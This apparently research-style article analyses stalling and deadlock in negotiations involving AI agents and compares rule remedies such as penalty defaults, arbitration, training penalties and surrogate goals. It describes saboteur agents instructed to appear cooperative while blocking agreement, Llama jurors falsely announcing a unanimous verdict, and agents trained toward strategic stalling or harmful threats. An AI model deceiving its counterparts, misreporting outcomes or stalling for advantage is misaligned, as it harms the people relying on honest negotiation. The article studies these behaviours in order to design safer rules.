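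*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which groups of agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models had 50 rounds to agree on one number. The honest agents didn't care which number they chose. Saboteurs had instructions to look cooperative while preventing agreement, and they won if time ran out.

Adding even one saboteur to eight honest agents made agreement much rarer, mostly by causing timeouts. Saboteurs had to keep the honest agents confused about whether they agreed, because voting alone couldn't keep the game going. The game stopped once two thirds of the agents voted to stop, and with at most four saboteurs, the eight honest agents always had enough votes.

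But the groups often failed even without saboteurs, with only 41.6% of games ending in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. Merely telling the larger model that saboteurs might be present lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures in groups with few enough saboteurs that a simple algorithm could guarantee agreement. Timeouts in such groups are therefore weak evidence that any agent was trying to cause one.

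### Twelve jurors who wouldn't move

Deadlock can also come from agents that never change their minds. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades eleven others to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve agents played the jurors, using either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout. A verdict had to be unanimous, so any juror could block one.

Seventeen of the 18 trials ended without a verdict. Ersoz stopped a trial after three votes in a row in which nobody had changed sides, well before the limit of 150 turns. With GPT-4o, about one vote changed per trial. With Llama-4-Scout, the average number of vote changes per trial rose from two to six when Ersoz asked jurors to keep an open mind.

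These jurors weren't stalling, because they gained nothing from a hung jury. Their instructions gave most of them a personality, a list of arguments and an opening vote, which would tend to make them stubborn. But the opening votes don't fully explain the rigidity, since GPT-4o was just as rigid when Ersoz removed them. Ersoz attributes this to the training that makes GPT-4o a safe and consistent assistant, but a comparison of two models that differ in many ways can't establish that.

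Some of the Llama jurors even tried to end the deliberation early. They announced a unanimous verdict that the jury hadn't reached, and sometimes wrote that they were leaving the room. An agent waiting for a hung jury would have no reason to do this.

### What the first-agent default would reward

In Kaesberg's discussion system, the first agent's answer wins if voting never selects an answer. Suppose three agents know this rule, and each represents a client who wants their own answer to win.

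If each agent has one vote, the first agent should always vote for itself. It wins unless the other two vote for the same rival answer, so it would use the discussion to keep them from agreeing on one.

The other two have a strong reason to unite but may disagree about whose answer to support. Suppose each values its own answer at 100, the other's at 40 and the first agent's at 10. If they can't coordinate before the last vote, there is an equilibrium in which each votes for the other's answer a quarter of the time. They then form a majority in 37.5% of cases, and the first agent wins in the other 62.5%.

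Approval voting would make it even easier for the first agent to win. If the other two agents each approve both their own answer and the other's, those answers tie for first, and the first agent wins with only its own vote. The other two can beat it only by approving one of their answers and leaving out the other. Extra rounds may not break the tie. On one general-knowledge test, Kaesberg and colleagues found that approval voting produced a decision at the first vote in about 27% of discussions and at a later vote in only another 14%.

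The first agent might not need a tie to influence the outcome. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that later agents often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own, so speaking first gave it some control over the agenda.

If developers trained such agents to make their own answers win, the first agent would get the same reward for a tie as for winning the vote. The other two would get the same reward for a tie as for losing to the first agent. Training would therefore push an agent toward ties when it spoke first and toward quick agreement when it didn't, as long as it could tell whether it was first.

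## Which negotiation rules weaken the incentive to stall?

Choosing the winning answer at random after a tie would largely fix the problem with the first-agent rule, because the first agent would win a third of the ties instead of all of them and would gain much less by causing one. Besides the default, a rule can change the time limit, who decides after a failure, or how developers train the agents.

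These remedies matter most when A really prefers the default. In the 100-unit example, A prefers it when the default gives A 60 units and the other party 10, and the only possible deals are the two fixed packages, which split the units 55/45 and 45/55.

### Making the default worse

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults", rules that fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties wouldn't want. In US law, for example, a court will usually supply a missing price in a sale of goods but not a missing quantity, so the parties have a strong reason to write the quantity down.

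The same idea works against stalling. If a rule takes 10 units from each side's default, the default becomes (50, 0), and A prefers the package worth 55 to the default. The rule doesn't have to favour B, because Nash's solution depends on the difference between the two defaults. If the parties could divide the 100 units freely, they would still agree on 75/25. A default of (0, 0) would also end the stalling, but it would move the freely divided deal to 50/50.

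A smaller cut can stop A from holding out. In the earlier example, B's default was worth either 10 or 30, and A gambled on demanding 90 because that averaged 75, while the safe demand gave 70. If each side loses 6 units when talks fail, A can safely demand 76, and gambling on 96 still averages 75. A therefore makes the safe demand, and no talks fail. B gets 24 either way, which is 14 more than before if its default was worth 10 and 6 less if it was worth 30.

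Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) compared several arbitration systems in the laboratory and found fewer disputes when a dispute cost the parties more. They counted disputes of every kind, so the result isn't specific to stalling.

The penalty also hurts honest negotiators. If a fifth of negotiations fail for ordinary reasons, as in many experiments, destroying 10 units on each side after each failure wastes an average of 4 units per negotiation. Persuading a staller to sign saves 30 units, so the penalty is worthwhile only if it persuades one in more than about 13% of negotiations. It can harm outsiders too, as a government shutdown does, which is one argument for automatic budget rules.

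Someone also has to enforce the penalty. Once the talks have failed, both sides would be better off cancelling it, and if A expects them to do so, A will stall anyway.

### Equal defaults and fading ones

Another rule divides the default's 70 units equally. With a default of (35, 35), A prefers either package to failure. But if the parties can divide the 100 units freely, the expected deal moves from 75/25 to 50/50, so A has a good reason to oppose the rule.

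An equal default isn't enough on its own. If the default were (50, 50), each side would refuse the other's favourite package and every negotiation would fail, though this would do no harm because the default would already be worth 100 in total.

Some missing contract terms, such as the price, only divide money between the parties, so no single term is the most efficient. In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) argues that these gaps should be filled with the terms the parties would have agreed on, given their bargaining power. By that standard, equal defaults are wrong if A was in a stronger position. But changing the default from (60, 10) to (50, 0) still respects A's strength, because it leads to the same 75/25 deal, and it removes the reason to stall.

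A default can also lose value over time. If the parties receive it only after round ten, only its final value matters, so fading has the same effect as a cut. Fading makes more difference when the parties receive value under the old terms during the talks. In the ten-day version of the example, A gets 6 units a day under the old terms and 5.5 under its better package. If the amount A gets under the old terms falls by half a unit each day, A gains from delay only on the first day, breaks even on the second and loses after that.

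Inflation erodes the value of an old wage without any rule. New York's yearly steps have the opposite effect, because they raise a teacher's pay while the talks continue. A fading default can also give B a reason to wait, because by day five A would prefer even B's favourite package to the old terms. B would lose too much by waiting that long here, but might not if B also did well under the old terms.

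### Changing the clock

Making the final round unpredictable weakens the incentive to stall because nobody can plan to make the last offer. With a fixed end at round ten and 100 units to divide freely, A could get 90 by making the last offer. If each refusal instead carries a 10% chance of ending the talks, A gets about 75 regardless of who proposes first, so A no longer gains by waiting to make the last offer.

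Ending the negotiation at random does nothing to stop A from stalling when only the two packages are available. Each time A refuses, it has a 10% chance of getting its 60 units at once, while B loses 3.5 units on average compared with signing A's better package. The rule therefore puts more pressure on B, the side that already wants a deal.

A random end also interrupts useful talks. If a good deal takes six rounds to find, a 10% chance of ending after each refusal stops 41% of negotiations before then. There is little direct evidence on whether random endings reduce stalling. Cao and colleagues used a random number of turns to prevent last-turn ultimatums but didn't test its effect on stalling. In Fanning's model, an uncertain deadline still produces late deals.

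Penalizing each round without a deal is more promising. The penalty has to apply to both sides, because if it applied only to the side that refuses, A could make offers B would never accept and B alone would be penalized. Suppose each side loses 1 unit for every round without a deal. Letting all ten rounds pass then leaves A with 50, so A should sign the package worth 55 in round one.

This charge deters stalling only in the early rounds. By round seven, A can't recover the units it lost in the first six. Waiting from then on would take 4 more units and leave 56 of the 60, so A should stall. A single charge of 6 units for a timeout would deter A in every round, including the last.

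Language models seem to respond to penalties for delay. Liang and Xu's agents took more rounds when delay no longer reduced their payoffs. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* also used a small penalty for long negotiations, but every seller faced the same penalty, so its effect is unknown.

A charge per round discourages useful bargaining as well as stalling. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five strong models. When buying, OpenAI's o3 averaged 6.5 rounds, reached a deal in 98% of the cases where one was worthwhile and won 47% of the surplus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also as a buyer, averaged 5.7 rounds, reached a deal in 86% of such cases and won 24%. Shorter negotiations are clearly not always better, though the models also differed in other ways.

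### Letting an arbitrator decide

Under conventional arbitration, if the talks fail, an outsider decides the outcome and can impose any settlement. A can then no longer count on getting 60 units by waiting. But failure also wastes less, because the arbitrator can hand out all 100 units, so both sides have less reason to agree.

Suppose the arbitrator picks one of the two packages at random. Each side then expects 50 units on average if the talks fail, so neither will accept the other's favourite package. Every negotiation fails unless each side's arbitration fee is at least 5 units. Failure now wastes only the fees, instead of 30 units. But if A knows that the arbitrator favours it, the award becomes a new default, and A has a reason to stall until arbitration.

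Conventional arbitration can also discourage concessions, which is known as the chilling effect. If the arbitrator tends to meet the parties halfway, and A asks for 90 while B offers A 50, A gets 70. If A had come down to 80 during the talks, it would have got only 65.

In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. An extreme offer is risky because the arbitrator may choose the other side's. Stevens hoped this risk would make the parties settle by themselves.

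Later theory was less encouraging. Suppose A and B both know that the arbitrator's idea of a fair share for A is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 90, and that the arbitrator will choose the offer closer to it. A does best by asking for 90, and B does best by offering 60. A more moderate offer would be chosen more often, but it would give up at least as much as it gained. The offers therefore don't meet in the middle, and A gets 75 on average, the same as under conventional arbitration. The result is riskier, though, because A always gets either 60 or 90.

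Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest arbitration, outcomes, and the incentive to bargain*, studied how uncertainty about the arbitrator's award affects the incentive to settle. If A and B both expect the arbitrator to award A 75 units, and each would give up 3 to avoid the risk, A will accept 72 and B will let A have up to 78, so they can settle. But if A expects to get 80 and B expects A to get 70, A will want at least 77 and B will offer at most 73, so they can't. Farber and Katz thought that dislike of risk probably outweighs such differences in expectations in practice, although the evidence wasn't conclusive. They also warned that uncertainty about the arbitrator may fade over time, which would lead to more arbitration.

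In a laboratory experiment, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues found fewer disputes when a conventional arbitrator's award was harder to predict, as the theory implies. But disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under a comparable conventional system. They reported these results in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990), the working paper behind the 1992 study.

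### More experiments on arbitration

Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, had 48 pairs of students bargain over $2 a round. The pairs failed to agree more often under every kind of arbitration than when they lost the $2 if they didn't agree. Final-offer arbitration led to somewhat more failures than conventional arbitration, though the difference was significant in only some analyses.

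Dickinson also tested a combined rule. If the arbitrator's own view falls between the two final offers, the arbitrator chooses the closer offer. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes their own view. In theory, this should draw the offers together, because a party that makes a moderate offer can still get more than it asked for if the arbitrator thinks it deserves more. But the students' offers stayed about as far apart as under final-offer arbitration, and the combined rule led to the most failed negotiations.

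Dickinson suggests optimism as the reason. In separate experiments, each side expected the arbitrator to lean its way, and their expectations differed by about 29 cents of the $2. When final offers are as far apart as the students' were, an optimist expects to win more often than not and so finds the gamble attractive.

In *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, Kritikos found that about 10% of negotiations failed when the parties got nothing for failing to agree, and a third failed under conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration produced only slightly more failures than having no arbitrator, and equal splits rose from less than half of the cases to 80%.

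Timing may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) ran 1,530 negotiations in which a payer made one settlement offer to a claimant. The claimant knew whether its case was strong, but the payer knew only that a third of cases were strong. Going to arbitration cost each side 75 cents.

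| Procedure | Negotiations that failed | Theory predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 41% | 33% |
| Final offers filed after the talks | 56% | 33% |
| Final offers filed before the talks | 37% | 25% |

When the parties file their offers after the talks, a refusal suggests to the payer that the claimant has a strong case. The payer should then file a more generous offer, so refusing becomes attractive even to a claimant with a weak case. Such a claimant can expect 180 cents from arbitration, compared with 100 under the conventional system. Many payers apparently overlooked this, since 35% of their settlement offers were too low even for a weak case.

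Most earlier experiments used this version, but the American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time for talks. The poor record of final-offer arbitration may therefore be partly due to a version that those rules avoid. Dispute rates also include failures from causes other than stalling, so neither system has been proven better at reducing stalling.

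### Punishing failure in training

A developer can train the agent to avoid failure without changing the negotiation rules. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a failure scored less than the seller's worst contract, so the seller could never gain by stalling. The developers set this penalty before training and never varied it, so the study doesn't show how large a penalty needs to be to discourage stalling.

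When training understates the value of the default, the agent can no longer tell a useful failure to agree from a wasteful one. Suppose the default gives A's owner 60 units, but training scores it as 40. A will learn to sign the package worth 55, which ends the stalling. It will also learn to sign the package worth 45, or any other deal above 40, even when the owner would do better with no deal.

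A penalty of just over 5 units would be enough in this example, but a developer seldom knows in advance how far the available deals will fall short of the default. Even with the right penalty, A's owner loses 5 units each time A signs, while B gains 35. A's owner therefore wouldn't choose the penalty voluntarily, even though the two sides together gain 30 units. Someone with authority over both sides would have to require it, or B would have to compensate A's owner.

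Bergemann and colleagues found that some of their sellers learned to sell at a loss, and they suggest penalising bad deals as well as failures to agree. They also recommend more varied opponents and training an agent to respect its limits before it learns to maximise profit. Penalising both failures and bad deals works well if some deal beats the default, because the agent can then avoid both penalties. But if the only choice is between the default and the two packages, the agent will choose whichever has the smaller penalty, and the original problem remains.

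A more precise rule would penalise a failure only when some deal would have left both sides better off. The developer can check this in training because they know both sides' payoffs. The agent usually doesn't know them, so it may still become too eager to settle when it can't tell whether a good deal exists. The rule would also leave A free to stall when only the two packages are available, which is right for A's owner but not for the two sides together.

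Other changes help agents that fail to reach a deal by accident. Showing agents the time left or how many parties gain from a proposal has produced more agreements, but a staller could use the same information to stall more effectively.

### When each side chooses its threat

The defaults discussed so far come from outside the negotiation. In 1953 Nash studied a game in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail and has to stick to that choice. The two choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then reach Nash's bargaining solution for that point.

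If A and B can divide the 100 units freely, lowering B's default payoff helps A as much as raising A's own by the same amount. Suppose each side can threaten to do damage if the negotiation fails, and that carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff by 10 units and the other side's by 30.

| Who threatens | Payoffs if the talks fail | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (60, 10) | 75/25 |
| Only A | (50, −20) | 85/15 |
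| Only B | (30, 0) | 65/35 |
| Both | (20, −30) | 75/25 |

Each side gains 10 units by making the threat, whatever the other does. If both do so, they reach the same deal as before, but together they would now lose 80 more units if the negotiation failed.

The model rewards each side for finding new ways to hurt the other, because stronger threats win better terms. This is true even if rational parties always agree and so never carry out their threats, and real talks often fail. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor makes this criticism of a related rule, the CoCo value, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. Under that rule, if you can do something that costs you nothing and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to prevent, you can demand $500 for not doing it.

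Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points", where the disagreement point consists of actions that are each side's best response to the other's if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat in the example means losing 10 units for no gain once the talks are over, so neither side would do it. The disagreement point therefore stays at (60, 10) and the deal at 75/25.

Many games have several pairs of actions that are best responses to each other, and Diffractor's proposal has no principled way to choose one. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to more than two parties, because what a group can get depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

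A reader of the post also objected that an agent that can commit to a policy in advance may do better by committing to the harmful threat, even if it would regret carrying it out. Diffractor replied that a party should take a threat seriously only if the other side would still want to carry it out after the talks failed. The reader also noted that the kinder rule gives agents a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. If A's owner built an agent that enjoyed doing damage, the damage would become a best response and would count again.

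Removing threats stops the two sides from making a failure worse, but it doesn't solve the stalling problem either, since A's default is still worth 60.

### Safe Pareto improvements

AI agents may be able to commit to threats and demands more firmly than people can. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes two agents, A and B, that can commit in advance to how they will bargain, including what each will do if the talks fail. If A has committed to demanding 80 units and B to demanding 50, they can't agree, and each carries out its plan for failure.

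A safe Pareto improvement would make such a failure less harmful. It changes how the parties bargain and leaves each of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Suppose A and B have both made the threats in the table, so a failure gives them (20, −30). They could agree to bargain as if the threats were real but cancel them if the talks fail, which would restore (60, 10). Each would get 40 units more after a failure, and neither would need to change its demands or agree on what is fair.

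In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) apply the idea to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each loses 9 points if neither swerves and gets 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree to replace every payoff v with v/2 + 2.5, which turns −9 into −2, 1 into 3 and 3 into 4, and leaves 5 unchanged. No outcome is worse than before, and the choices compare as they did before, so both drivers should choose as they would have anyway.

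The extra points come from an option the second driver would never choose alone, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. When the first driver wins, the drivers use that option and the first transfers 3 points to the second, leaving them with 5 and 3. In randomly generated games, allowing such transfers made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger. If the parties can also make contracts with an outsider, improvements exist in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

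Giving an agent a surrogate goal can also make threats less harmful. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can build an agent that cares as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob suffers no harm if she carries out the threat.

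Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested ways to give models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Describing the goal in a prompt didn't work well, but a three-step method did much better. The model checked for a threat to burn money, translated it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh conversation, without knowing that the real threat was harmless. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the intended responses about as well but had more side effects on other decisions about burning money.

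These models are now old, and newer ones may follow the prompt better. The scenarios also allowed agents only to give in or refuse. Equal treatment is harder to define when an agent can also make a counteroffer or run its own advertisements.

Safe Pareto improvements also raise a selection problem. A might propose (60, 10) as the milder failure and B might prefer (35, 35), though either is better for both sides than (20, −30). *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that renegotiate after making incompatible demands. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs and what they can verify, no agent does worse than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. With demands of 80 from A and 50 from B, A would get at least 50 and B at least 20.

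The justification for adopting a change is also incomplete, because the parties might prefer a different strategy altogether even if the change improves on their original ones. The 2024 paper partly addresses this by allowing any original strategies instead of assuming one way of bargaining.

For stalling, the most serious objection to making failure milder is that it also makes failure more attractive. When failure yields (20, −30), A prefers either package. Once the parties agree to cancel their threats, A can get 60 by failing and has a reason to stall again. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, recognises the general problem that agents may demand more if they expect failure to be less harmful. It expects the other parties to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, but how to define and check this is still unresolved.

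A surrogate goal could help here if A adopts it before deciding what to demand. A would hand the negotiation to an agent that values a cancelled threat as if B had carried it out. That agent would value failure at only 30, so it would sign either package, even though A's owner would get 60 from the default. B would need to verify that the agent has this goal, and the owner would have to accept a deal worth 5 or 15 units less than stalling.
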